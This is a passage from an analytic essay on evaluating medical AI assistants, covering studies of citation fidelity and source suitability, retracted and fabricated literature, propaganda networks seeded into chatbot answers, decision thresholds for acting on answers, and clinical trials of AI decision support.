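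All these models have had successors, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The rates are also hard to compare because one team counted citations, another sentences and a third whole answers. In all the studies, though, a working link was weak evidence that the source supported the claim.

### Whether the source is suitable

A page can fully support a sentence and still be a poor source of medical information. Seo and colleagues tried to measure both support and source quality, on a much larger scale than the other studies. Their dataset, CiteTrace, starts from 11,200 questions asked on 28 Stack Exchange sites, public forums on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They put every question to ten models with web search and collected the pages the models cited, which gave them 761,495 sentence-source pairs that they could evaluate.

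An AI judge scored each pair from 1 to 5 for support (called "fidelity" in the paper) by comparing the sentence with the page. For suitability, the judge classified the subject of the question and the kind of page, then read the score from a grid. A personal blog, for example, might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Panels of ten specialists per subject independently rated the cells of the grid, and their ratings agreed closely. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

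On this measure, 30.6% of citations failed on fidelity and 27.1% on suitability. More than half of citations were to blogs, social media or company websites, while official institutions and research papers made up about a quarter. Suitability failures were nearly twice as common on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, where bad information can do the most damage.

Seo and colleagues also checked whether the cited page's purpose fitted the question, for example whether a model had cited an advertisement for a factual question. Only 5.1% of citations failed that check, and 0.42% failed all three measures, exactly the share expected if the failures were independent. Roughly half of the citations passed both fidelity and suitability. A hospital that tested only one of the two would therefore miss many of the bad citations.

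GPT-5 picked unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources least often, at 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between choosing suitable sources and representing them accurately, which no model avoids.

That description is probably too strong. Claude Haiku ranked sixth of the ten on suitability, so four models chose worse sources and also misrepresented them more often. One of Perplexity's models failed on fidelity about half as often as its sister model, and its sources were almost as suitable. Most of the variation in both measures was between companies rather than between models from the same company. That suggests the models' search systems matter a lot, and a company could presumably improve its search without making its model less faithful to its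 sources.

CiteTrace also relied on a single AI model, gpt-4o-mini, for all its classifications. The model agreed well with people on samples of 200 per measure, but any consistent bias would affect the whole dataset. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the web addresses, because many forums block automated visitors. They argue that their failure rates are therefore lower bounds. This is plausible for suitability, since the missing pages came largely from the kinds of site that tend to score badly. It is much less clear for fidelity, because a model can quote a forum post accurately.

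The headline figure for whole answers also needs careful reading. The share of users who meet at least one misleading citation is given as up to 96% in the abstract and up to 90% in the introduction. In the results section, the figure ranges from 71.3% to 96.1%, depending on the model, and counts answers rather than users. An answer with many citations can easily contain a bad one. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed on fidelity, but it gave nearly 13 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such failure. Some of those failures may concern passing remarks that no reader would act on.

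The hospital would need its own standard for which sources are suitable. A rule against company websites would exclude many advertisements, but also the manufacturer's official product information, which is often the best source for a dose. An excellent page from a trustworthy publisher can also be unsuitable because it covers the wrong patients, as when a nurse asks about a child and the assistant cites the national guidance for adults.

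### Faithful repetition of a false page

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers not yet reviewed. Looking at screens supposedly gave people the condition, with sore eyes and pink eyelids as symptoms. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the papers said outright that it was made up.

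By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania a relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. According to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*, Perplexity gave a prevalence of one person in 90,000. Human experts made the same mistake in a peer-reviewed paper that cited one of the preprints as evidence of an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper only after reporters from *Nature* got in touch.

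Suppose a chatbot had written that blue light causes bixonimania and cited one of these preprints. The preprint existed at the time and supported the claim. A grid that scored sources by type might well have classed it as a research paper and passed it. The claim would still have been false, because the disease does not exist.

A citation check will pass any answer like this, however well the judge does its job. The check asks whether the sentence matches the page, and if both contain the same error, they match. The following formula connects support to truth:

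share true = s × t₁ + (1 − s) × t₀

Here s is the share of statements that the cited pages support, t₁ is the share of supported statements that are true, and t₀ is the share of unsupported statements that are true. As the vaccine example shows, t₀ is rarely zero, because a model can state a fact correctly and attach the wrong link to it.

Say the pharmacists draw 200 cited statements at random from the medicines assistant's answers, and the cited pages support 190 of them, or 95%. If 90% of the supported statements are true and half of the unsupported ones are, the result is

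0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88

so 176 of the 200 statements are true. (This does not contradict the 285 correct answers out of 300. An answer contains several statements, including side remarks that the pharmacists' key does not cover.) The citation check measured only the 95%. The other two numbers could have been almost anything. If only 70% of the supported statements were true, the total would be 69%, and if 99% were, it would be nearly 97%. The citation score would be 95% in each case.

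The hospital can also use the formula to decide where to put its effort. If the maker corrected every unsupported statement so that the cited page supported it, and the corrected statements were true as often as the other supported ones, the share of true statements would rise from 88% to 90%. Better sources could raise that share by much more. In a field where most pages are wrong, a model that followed its sources more faithfully could become less accurate.

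### Retracted papers and outdated pages

Unlike invented diseases, retracted papers, which a journal has published and then withdrawn, are not rare. Researchers have tested AI tools on them several times, partly because they can confirm each paper's status in a public record.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, ranging from a request for an overview of the topic to why the journal had retracted the article. ChatGPT 5 did best and answered all five questions acceptably for eight of the articles. Three tools designed for researchers did not do this for any article. When asked only for an overview or a list of relevant articles, the tools included the retracted one without a warning in 13% to 53% of cases.

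Ten of the 15 were the most cited retracted articles on record, so they are unusually likely to turn up in an overview. But their retractions are unusually well known, so a tool that fails to flag them would probably do no better with obscure ones. The tests took place between June and September 2025, and current tools may be better at looking up a paper's status.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots about 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 of its answers and pointed out the retraction in 47 of them. Each question described the conclusion of a retracted paper and asked which study had reached it, so an ordinary user would not see this rate. A test that counted only retracted sources would have ranked DeepSeek first, because it used a retracted paper only once, even though it made up its references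 in 82 of the 93 answers.

Asking a model whether a paper has been retracted is of little use if the model can't look it up. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three offline models on 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly answered "not retracted" for 82%, 84% and 88% of them. They rarely made the opposite mistake, with at most 55 false claims of retraction in a comparison set of 34,070 articles. Because even the best model answered "not retracted" for 82% of the retracted articles and nearly all the sound ones, that answer should raise the odds that an article is sound by a factor of only about 1.2.

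Some findings in a retracted paper may still be correct, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism or breaches of research ethics. But a reader who relied on the paper now needs another reason to believe those findings.

Outdated pages raise the same problem, but without a public notice. A page that gave the right dose in 2022 may still be online after the recommendation has changed, and it will still support the assistant's sentence. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a small open model that confidently repeated a scientific claim despite later corrections. That model answered from memory, so a search might have helped if it had found the correction rather than the old page.

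### Many pages with one origin

Readers often trust a statement more when several pages agree on it, which is sensible if the pages are independent. Suppose each of three drug websites gives the wrong dose 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If two of them copied the third, the chance is one in ten, the same as for a single page. The pages look alike in both cases, and a citation check would count three supporting sources either way.

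The best-known deliberate example is a network of about 150 websites called Pravda. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) adds that it republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces no original content. An answer that cited five of these sites might appear to have five independent sources when it had only one.

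It is unclear how often this material reaches users. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread and found that they repeated the claims in about a third of answers. A later academic study, reported on the University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS, 2025), put 13 prompts to four chatbots and found a much lower rate. In that study, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

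The choice of questions may explain much of this difference. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes "data voids", subjects with so little reliable information that a false story faces no competition. A chatbot that searches for such a story will mostly find copies of it. On a subject that established newspapers have covered, the same chatbot will also find their reports. A test full of data voids will therefore give a much higher figure than one without them, and neither the 33% nor the 5% is a rate for ordinary questions.

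Counting links to suspect outlets measures which sources chatbots use. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* describes research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which put 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots. Nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets. An answer may legitimately cite such an outlet to report the Russian government's position, so this finding does not show how many answers contained false statements. ISD also found that the chatbots drew on roughly similar sources in all five languages it tested, so someone who repeated a question in Spanish for a second opinion might get the same sources again.

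Ordinary copying is probably a bigger concern for the hospital than propaganda. Many drug websites take their text from the manufacturer's product information, so their agreement mostly shows that they copied it correctly or all copied the same old version.

Researchers also copy references from other papers. Xu and colleagues cite an older estimate that authors copy a substantial fraction of their references without reading the originals. In their own survey of researchers, 41.5% admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them.

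A real paper can cite a study that does not exist. An audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 made-up references in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026). That is only about one in 24,000 of the 97.1 million references audited, but the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023. The made-up references were hard to spot because they were specific, correctly formatted and credited to real researchers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. If the assistant cites one of these papers for a claim that rests on a made-up study, the paper exists and supports the assistant's sentence even though the evidence behind the claim does not exist.

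### What would count as evidence of truth

The easiest first step is to check for corrections. A program can look up every cited paper in a database of retractions, and the hospital can compare the date of a cited drug page with the date of the latest official revision. Ordinary search results are a poor substitute. *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, a study of a retracted *Nature* paper, found that Google Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science did not reliably mark retracted papers in their results, although PubMed did. It also mentions a paper that was retracted 24 years after publication, while other papers were still citing it, so a clean record means only that nobody has corrected the paper so far.

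Independent sources are more informative, but someone has to establish that they are independent by tracing each page's information to its origin. Two clinical trials by different teams on different patients are independent, unlike two summaries of the same trial. This distinction is hard to automate. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Of these, 84 mentioned it only in passing, but the tools misclassified between 40% and 79% of those 84 as substantial discussions. A tool that makes this mistake may cite an article as the evidence for a finding that the article only repeats.

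An assistant may also be unable to reach the independent evidence. When Al Kalbani and colleagues had Claude Code, one of the tools, look for the articles itself, it found 15 of the 102. With access to a university library's subscriptions, it found 79. A tool without that access will tend to cite what is free to read, whether or not it is the best source.

Experts can catch errors that no lookup would reveal. In the same study, two specialists scored summaries of the articles without knowing which tool had written each one, and judged the summaries largely accurate but short on insight. One had led the published review of those articles and so could recognise a plausible mistake or a missing paper. Few testers will find reviewers who know their material that well. The study advises researchers to treat an AI-written summary as a list of claims to verify, which is also good advice for hospital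 staff reading a well-cited answer.

Primary data come closest to the facts, but how much they matter depends on the kind of statement. If the assistant states the maximum approved dose of a drug, the regulator's current document is enough to check it, because the regulator decides what dose is approved. But an official page cannot make it true that one drug prevents more strokes than another. The evidence for that is in the trials, and a pharmacist may have to read how the researchers chose the patients and counted the strokes.

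### The objection that every test rests on sources

One objection is that the answer key is one more document. The pharmacists took the correct doses from reference books, whose editors relied on regulators, who relied on reports of trials that other people had run. If a match with a web page does not establish truth, it is hard to see why a match with the key should.

Part of the objection is correct. No test of this kind compares an answer directly with the world, and answer keys can contain serious errors. The unsettled questions in Jeong's study have no answer key, so checking whether the cited articles support the answer may be the best anyone can do.

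The pharmacists chose the sources for the answer key before they saw the assistant's answers, whereas in a citation check the assistant chooses the document its answer is checked against. If the assistant reads a page with the wrong dose and repeats it, checking the answer against that page will not reveal the error. A key from an independent reference book can reveal it, but not if the pharmacists copied the key from the website that the assistant reads.

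Philosophers have long debated when people may believe something because someone else told them, a subject known as the epistemology of testimony. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that trust in testimony must rest on experience, particularly of how often similar reports have turned out to be true. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people may trust what others tell them without first collecting such evidence, unless they have a particular reason for doubt. Both views should allow that a nurse can learn a dose from a reference book, since most of what anyone knows about medicine comes from other people.

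On either view, the nurse's trust depends on facts about the source. For Hume, these include its track record, and for Reid, any signs that it is mistaken or dishonest, such as a retraction notice or an author with something to sell. A citation check establishes that the assistant has reported the page's statement accurately, but it collects neither kind of evidence. Accurate reporting matters because a careless assistant can distort good information, but it gives no reason to believe the source.

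A suitability check collects some indirect evidence about the source. CiteTrace's grid reflects specialists' agreement about which kinds of page deserve trust in each subject, but nobody then measured how often the statements on each kind of page were true. The grid would give a careless government page a better score than an accurate blog by a leading kidney specialist.

The pharmacists could measure this for the sites the assistant uses. They found 171 of the 190 supported statements in their sample to be true, and they might break the result down as follows.

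| Source | Supported statements | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medicines regulator's site | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| A commercial drug-information site | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Health blogs | 30 | 18 | 60% |

This is the kind of track record Hume had in mind, and the citation score of 95% included none of it. It gives the hospital a reason to ask the maker to restrict the search to the regulator's site, where a supported statement is much more likely to be true. The sample still leaves some uncertainty, since 99 true statements out of 100 give a 95% interval of about 95% to 99.8%. The record is also based on doses of established medicines, so it may be a poor guide to the site's advice on a drug that came out last month.

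## Why acting on a correct answer may still be unsafe

A patient can come to harm when a nurse acts on the medicines assistant's answer, even if the answer is correct, the cited page supports it and the regulator's own document confirms it. A pharmacist can check whether the answer is correct without knowing who asked, but whether acting on it is safe depends on who acts, for which patient and when. The hospital's test recorded only answers, not actions, so it cannot show whether acting on those answers is safe.

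### How a correct answer can lead to harm

A generally correct answer can be unsafe for a particular patient. Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult, and the assistant correctly gives four grams. But the patient is a malnourished woman who weighs 38 kilograms, and that much could damage her liver. A grader using the pharmacists' key would still mark the answer correct, because the question didn't include her weight.

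A correct answer can also leave out a warning. For example, an answer may give the correct standard dose of ibuprofen for back pain, but if the patient also takes warfarin, a blood thinner, the combination can cause serious bleeding. A grader that looks only for errors in what an answer states won't notice the missing warning. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, the answers from Copilot and Gemini were highly accurate overall but only moderately complete.

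A correct answer can be unsafe to act on if the question left out something important. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) devised a scenario in which a 23-year-old woman asks whether retinoids are a safe treatment for acne. Retinoid capsules can cause severe birth defects, so the answer depends on whether she means capsules or a cream, and on whether she could become pregnant. Someone without medical training may not know that either matters. Ryan and colleagues illustrate how a language model could help her redraft the question to include the details needed for a safe answer.

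A reader can also misread a correct answer. People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and some have died after taking it every day by mistake. If the assistant writes "10 mg once weekly", a tired nurse who has been giving out daily tablets all shift may read it as "10 mg once daily".

An answer can go out of date even when the web pages it relied on are still current. On Monday the assistant gives the right dose of the antibiotic gentamicin for a patient's kidney function, and a colleague copies it onto the handover sheet. By Thursday the patient's kidneys are failing and clear the drug more slowly, so the same dose is too high.

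Finally, some actions cannot be undone. If a patient gets the wrong dose of a cholesterol tablet tonight, a pharmacist can correct it tomorrow, probably with no harm done. But concentrated potassium injected quickly into a vein can stop the heart within minutes, so a nurse who reads a correct answer about potassium and then makes a mistake in diluting it has no chance to correct it.

### How sure a nurse has to be

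A simple rule from decision theory puts numbers on the difference between the cholesterol tablet and the potassium. Let G be the gain from acting on a right answer, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and p the probability that the answer is right. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected value of acting is

pG − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only when

p > L / (L + G)

If the loss is fifty times the gain, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%, so a 97% score doesn't justify acting. Out of 100 answers, 97 bring a gain of G each and three bring a loss of 50G each, for a net loss of 53G. At the 95% the pharmacists found when they marked the answers by hand, the net loss is 155G.

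The ratio of fifty and the ratios below are invented for illustration. In practice, the ratio would vary from one question to the next.

| Question | Loss compared with gain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Can the patient take this tablet with food? | Equal | 50% |
| What is the usual dose of this antibiotic? | 50 times | 98.0% |
| How fast can I inject this potassium? | 1,000 times | 99.9% |

No overall score can settle all three. The assistant scored 99.2% on routine questions, which is above the 98% threshold, although the margin of error extends below 98%. It scored 88.3% on complex questions, far below the threshold. The questions where a mistake would do the most damage are probably more often complex than routine.

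The gain from a correct answer may also be smaller than it looks. A nurse with a reference book would have found the dose anyway, so the assistant saves her perhaps two minutes. The harm from an overdose could be thousands of times greater than that gain. For a nurse in a remote clinic at night, with no book and no pharmacist to phone, the same answer might make it possible to treat an infection, so she could be right to act on it even though the first nurse would be wrong to.

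The rule has a bigger weakness, which is that it counts every right answer as a gain. The woman who weighs 38 kilograms and the patient who takes methotrexate every day both got right answers. Let q be the share of right answers that turn out well when somebody acts on them. If every other outcome costs L, the condition becomes

pq > L / (L + G)

With q at 97%, even an assistant that was never wrong would fall short of the 98% threshold.

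The rule can also be too pessimistic, because it counts every wrong answer as a loss. If staff caught four out of five wrong answers and ignored them, only 0.6 wrong answers per 100 would do harm. If every right answer did bring its gain, the total gain of 97G would outweigh the loss of 30G. So the hospital could err in either direction if it relied on the 97% score alone. It also needs to know how often right answers go wrong in use and how often staff catch the wrong ones, and the answer key contains neither figure.

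### Who decides how much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a more general version of this argument in 1953. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, he wrote, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. He gave the example that people would want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements as part of doing science.

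Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that accepting hypotheses isn't the scientist's job. Scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who have to act. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions, which may require different standards of evidence. Evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be enough to justify giving it to animals but not to children.

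Jeffrey's division of labour suits the hospital. The pharmacists can report how often the assistant is right on each type of question, and each ward can apply a threshold suited to its own patients. If the pharmacists instead declared the assistant safe, they would be weighing losses and gains for wards they may know little about.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and so still has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey denied that being confident to some degree means accepting a further hypothesis, and he seems right about that. But value judgements can enter before anyone calculates a probability. In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas gave the example of pathologists who examined slides of rat livers in studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. They had to classify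 each slide as cancerous or not, and borderline slides could reasonably be classified either way. The pharmacists make the same kind of choice when they decide whether to pass an answer that is correct but lacks a warning. Their choice affects the accuracy they report, and it may depend on which mistake they would rather make.

Jeffrey's reply also works only if the probability reaches the person who acts. A nurse using the assistant sees a sentence and a link. If the hospital installs it without telling her how reliable it is on her kind of question, she has no probability to compare with the threshold for acting.

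### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how often good answers turn into good decisions in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial of 1,298 adults in the UK (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered.

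The three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three AI models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which could search the internet. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses, with at most two from any one person.

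The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the averages for the models alone and the upper limits for their users. The control group's 47% comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

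People with an AI model were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Most people in every group chose the wrong one, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Information was lost both when the models answered and when participants chose what to write down. For every 100 scenarios, a model could have named a relevant condition in 95, but it did so in only about 69 on average, and participants wrote one down in at most 34. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions written down, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

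Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

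Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, the classic sign of such a bleed, so the difference in advice may have had a medical reason, although Bean and colleagues treat it as inconsistent advice in response to very similar messages. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because both participants had mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model could have asked how the headache began.

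None of the usual tests would have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same medical conditions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

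Simulated users were little better as a guide to how real users would do. The researchers replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o instructed to play a patient, and ran 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. Their scores only weakly predicted how often real participants chose the right action, and did not predict how often they named a relevant condition.

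The fall from 95% to 34% probably exaggerates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. But the same scoring applied to the control group, so the scoring can't easily explain why AI users did worse than people with a search engine. The course of action matters more for safety than the name of the illness, and the models alone chose the right course only 56% of the time, so better communication would not have been enough.

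The scenarios were also imaginary. Ethan Goh, a researcher at Stanford, pointed out in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may ask differently about their own health. A person with real gallstones knows where it hurts without reading it in a scenario, but may also be frightened and in pain, so it is hard to guess whether real patients would do better or worse.

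### Whether newer models close the gap

The participants used their models between August and October 2024, and all three models are now badly out of date. OpenAI told CNA Lifestyle that its current models are significantly better at health questions. Better answers would help, but half of the loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Newer models tested alone have had problems too. According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, GPT-5 gave both right and wrong recommendations for 42% of cases when researchers entered each case several times without changing it.

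A larger trial could show whether ordinary people now benefit more from AI advice. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a register entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a study of 6,360 participants that finished in July 2025. The study compared people who used the Chinese model DeepSeek with people who used a search engine.

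*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) gave 101 American generalist doctors six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, a much newer model, and two with any resource they liked. Their plans were better when they had access to AI, unlike the diagnoses in Bean's trial. But they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added everything the model suggested, the combined plans would have been better than both the doctors' actual plans and the model's. Those who used GPT-5.4 had only 1.8 exchanges with it per case on average, so some may have stopped reading too early.

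A different design may also help the public. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of an AI platform for assessing symptoms. After using it, people were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. Users of such platforms usually answer a series of questions, which would avoid many of the incomplete first messages in Bean's trial.

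### The harm of leaving things out

The threshold rule counted doing nothing as zero, but patients can also come to harm when nobody acts. Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark measures this. It starts from 100 cases in which a family doctor wrote to a Stanford specialist for advice, with details changed to protect the patients. Doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test, by the harm of taking the wrong ones or missing the right ones. An AI grader then checked which actions each system recommended.

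Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A system that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI models.

The rule can take this into account. If doing nothing has a cost D, acting pays when

p > (L − D) / (L + G)

With L at 50G and D at 10G, the threshold falls from 98% to 78%, and an assistant that is right 97% of the time exceeds it. A hospital that banned the assistant for missing the 98% threshold could then be harming patients. But D has to be based on what staff would do without the assistant. If they would phone the pharmacy and get a good answer ten minutes later, D is close to zero.

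The harm reported in NOHARM is what experts predicted, and no patients were treated according to the AI systems' plans. Some of the omissions may also matter less than they seem. The grader often counted an action as missing when the system had implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange unprompted. However, an error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe, which lowers the reported rate. Douglas had this sort of choice in mind. The figures are therefore better for comparing systems than for estimating how many patients would be injured.

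The pharmacists could use the method in their own test by adding required warnings to the answer key. An answer about the maximum dose of paracetamol would then pass only if it mentioned low body weight and liver disease. This would catch answers that omit a warning the pharmacists thought of, but it might also reward long answers that nurses don't finish reading.

### Measuring what happens to patients

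Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by letting clinicians act on AI advice and recording what happens. An early clinical test of a Google chatbot did this cautiously. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one under safety criteria set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The test had no comparison group, and zero stops in 98 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%. The study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), calls a good diagnostic conversation just one component of safe deployment.

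Much larger studies come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green when it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician can ignore, and red for a serious concern the clinician must read before continuing. The clinician makes the final decision. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic the patient didn't need.

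*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. OpenAI staff co-wrote the study, which is some reason for caution.

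This is much stronger evidence of benefit than any score on exam questions, because it comes from real visits. But it still measures what clinicians wrote in the records. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A later randomised trial at the same clinics used patients' health as the main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work of doctors in Kenya, to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

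Adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers reversed the estimate, to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. One likely reason is that the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI patients but only 9% of the others. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so based on this trial a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

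The officers with AI did write better treatment plans, as in the earlier study. But better plans may have had little effect on the failure rate because about 98% of patients in both groups had no failure within the two weeks. Many mistakes in treating a cold or a rash do no lasting damage. Penda's standards were also high before the trial, so the tool may have had less to correct than it would elsewhere.

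The officers also left good advice unused, as the doctors in the NOHARM study had. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision on whether to follow it justified in only 28.4% of cases.

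An average over thousands of patients can hide rare cases in which a tool greatly helps or harms someone. Michigan Public (2026) describes how a clinical officer called Njeri found an infant's heart defect with the help of AI Consult. Without it, she said, the child "would have just gone home". One such case per few thousand patients would hardly change the rate of treatment failure, and neither would an equally rare injury caused by the tool. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. They estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

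The hospital would meet the same difficulty if it randomly gave the medicines assistant to half its nurses. If 5% of doses contained an error and the assistant cut that to 4%, the pharmacists would need to check about 6,700 doses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect the same proportional fall in serious injuries, from 1 in 1,000 doses to 0.8 in 1,000, they would need about 350,000 doses in each group. The hospital could realistically run the first trial, but it would then have to assume that fewer dose errors mean fewer injured patients.

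## Why separate valid results may not add up to the broad claim

Suppose a trial showed that the medicines assistant reduced dose errors, and a study elsewhere showed that hospitals with fewer dose errors injure fewer patients. Even if both studies were sound, together they would not show that the assistant prevents injuries, because it might prevent mostly harmless errors and miss the ones that injure people.

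Reynolds argues that this is a general problem in AI evaluation, because the evidence for a broad claim often comes from organisations that did not plan their studies together. A developer tests a model, another company builds a product on it, and a customer studies how its own staff use the product. Reynolds states the principle as a formula:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

When one inference builds on another, having good enough evidence for each step for a stated use does not by itself support the two steps combined. The studies behind the steps may concern different things, or they may concern the same thing but leave out a factor that changes the result.

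### Studies that never meet

Reynolds takes his examples from legal research, where a lawyer asks an AI tool a question and gets a memo that cites court decisions and statutes. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of test questions when given all the legal texts it needs, and lawyers who review memos from a product with a search tool catch 99% of the citations the product invents. Multiplying the two figures gives about 89%, and someone might expect that share of the reviewed memos to be right.

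Now suppose that on 20% of requests the product's search misses a controlling case, one the court would have to follow. The test questions could not reveal this, because the model never had to search. The reviewers' instructions covered only invented cases, not missing ones. Both percentages are still correct, but a fifth of the finished memos have a serious defect.

Reynolds calls this spurious adjacency. Anyone can find the gap by comparing the two studies on the five fields that described the medicines test. The object changes from a model to a product with a search tool, the population from self-contained questions to research requests, and the outcome from correct answers to invented citations. More data of either kind would not close the gap. The firm would need lawyers to list the controlling cases before they see the memos, and then count how many the memos omit.

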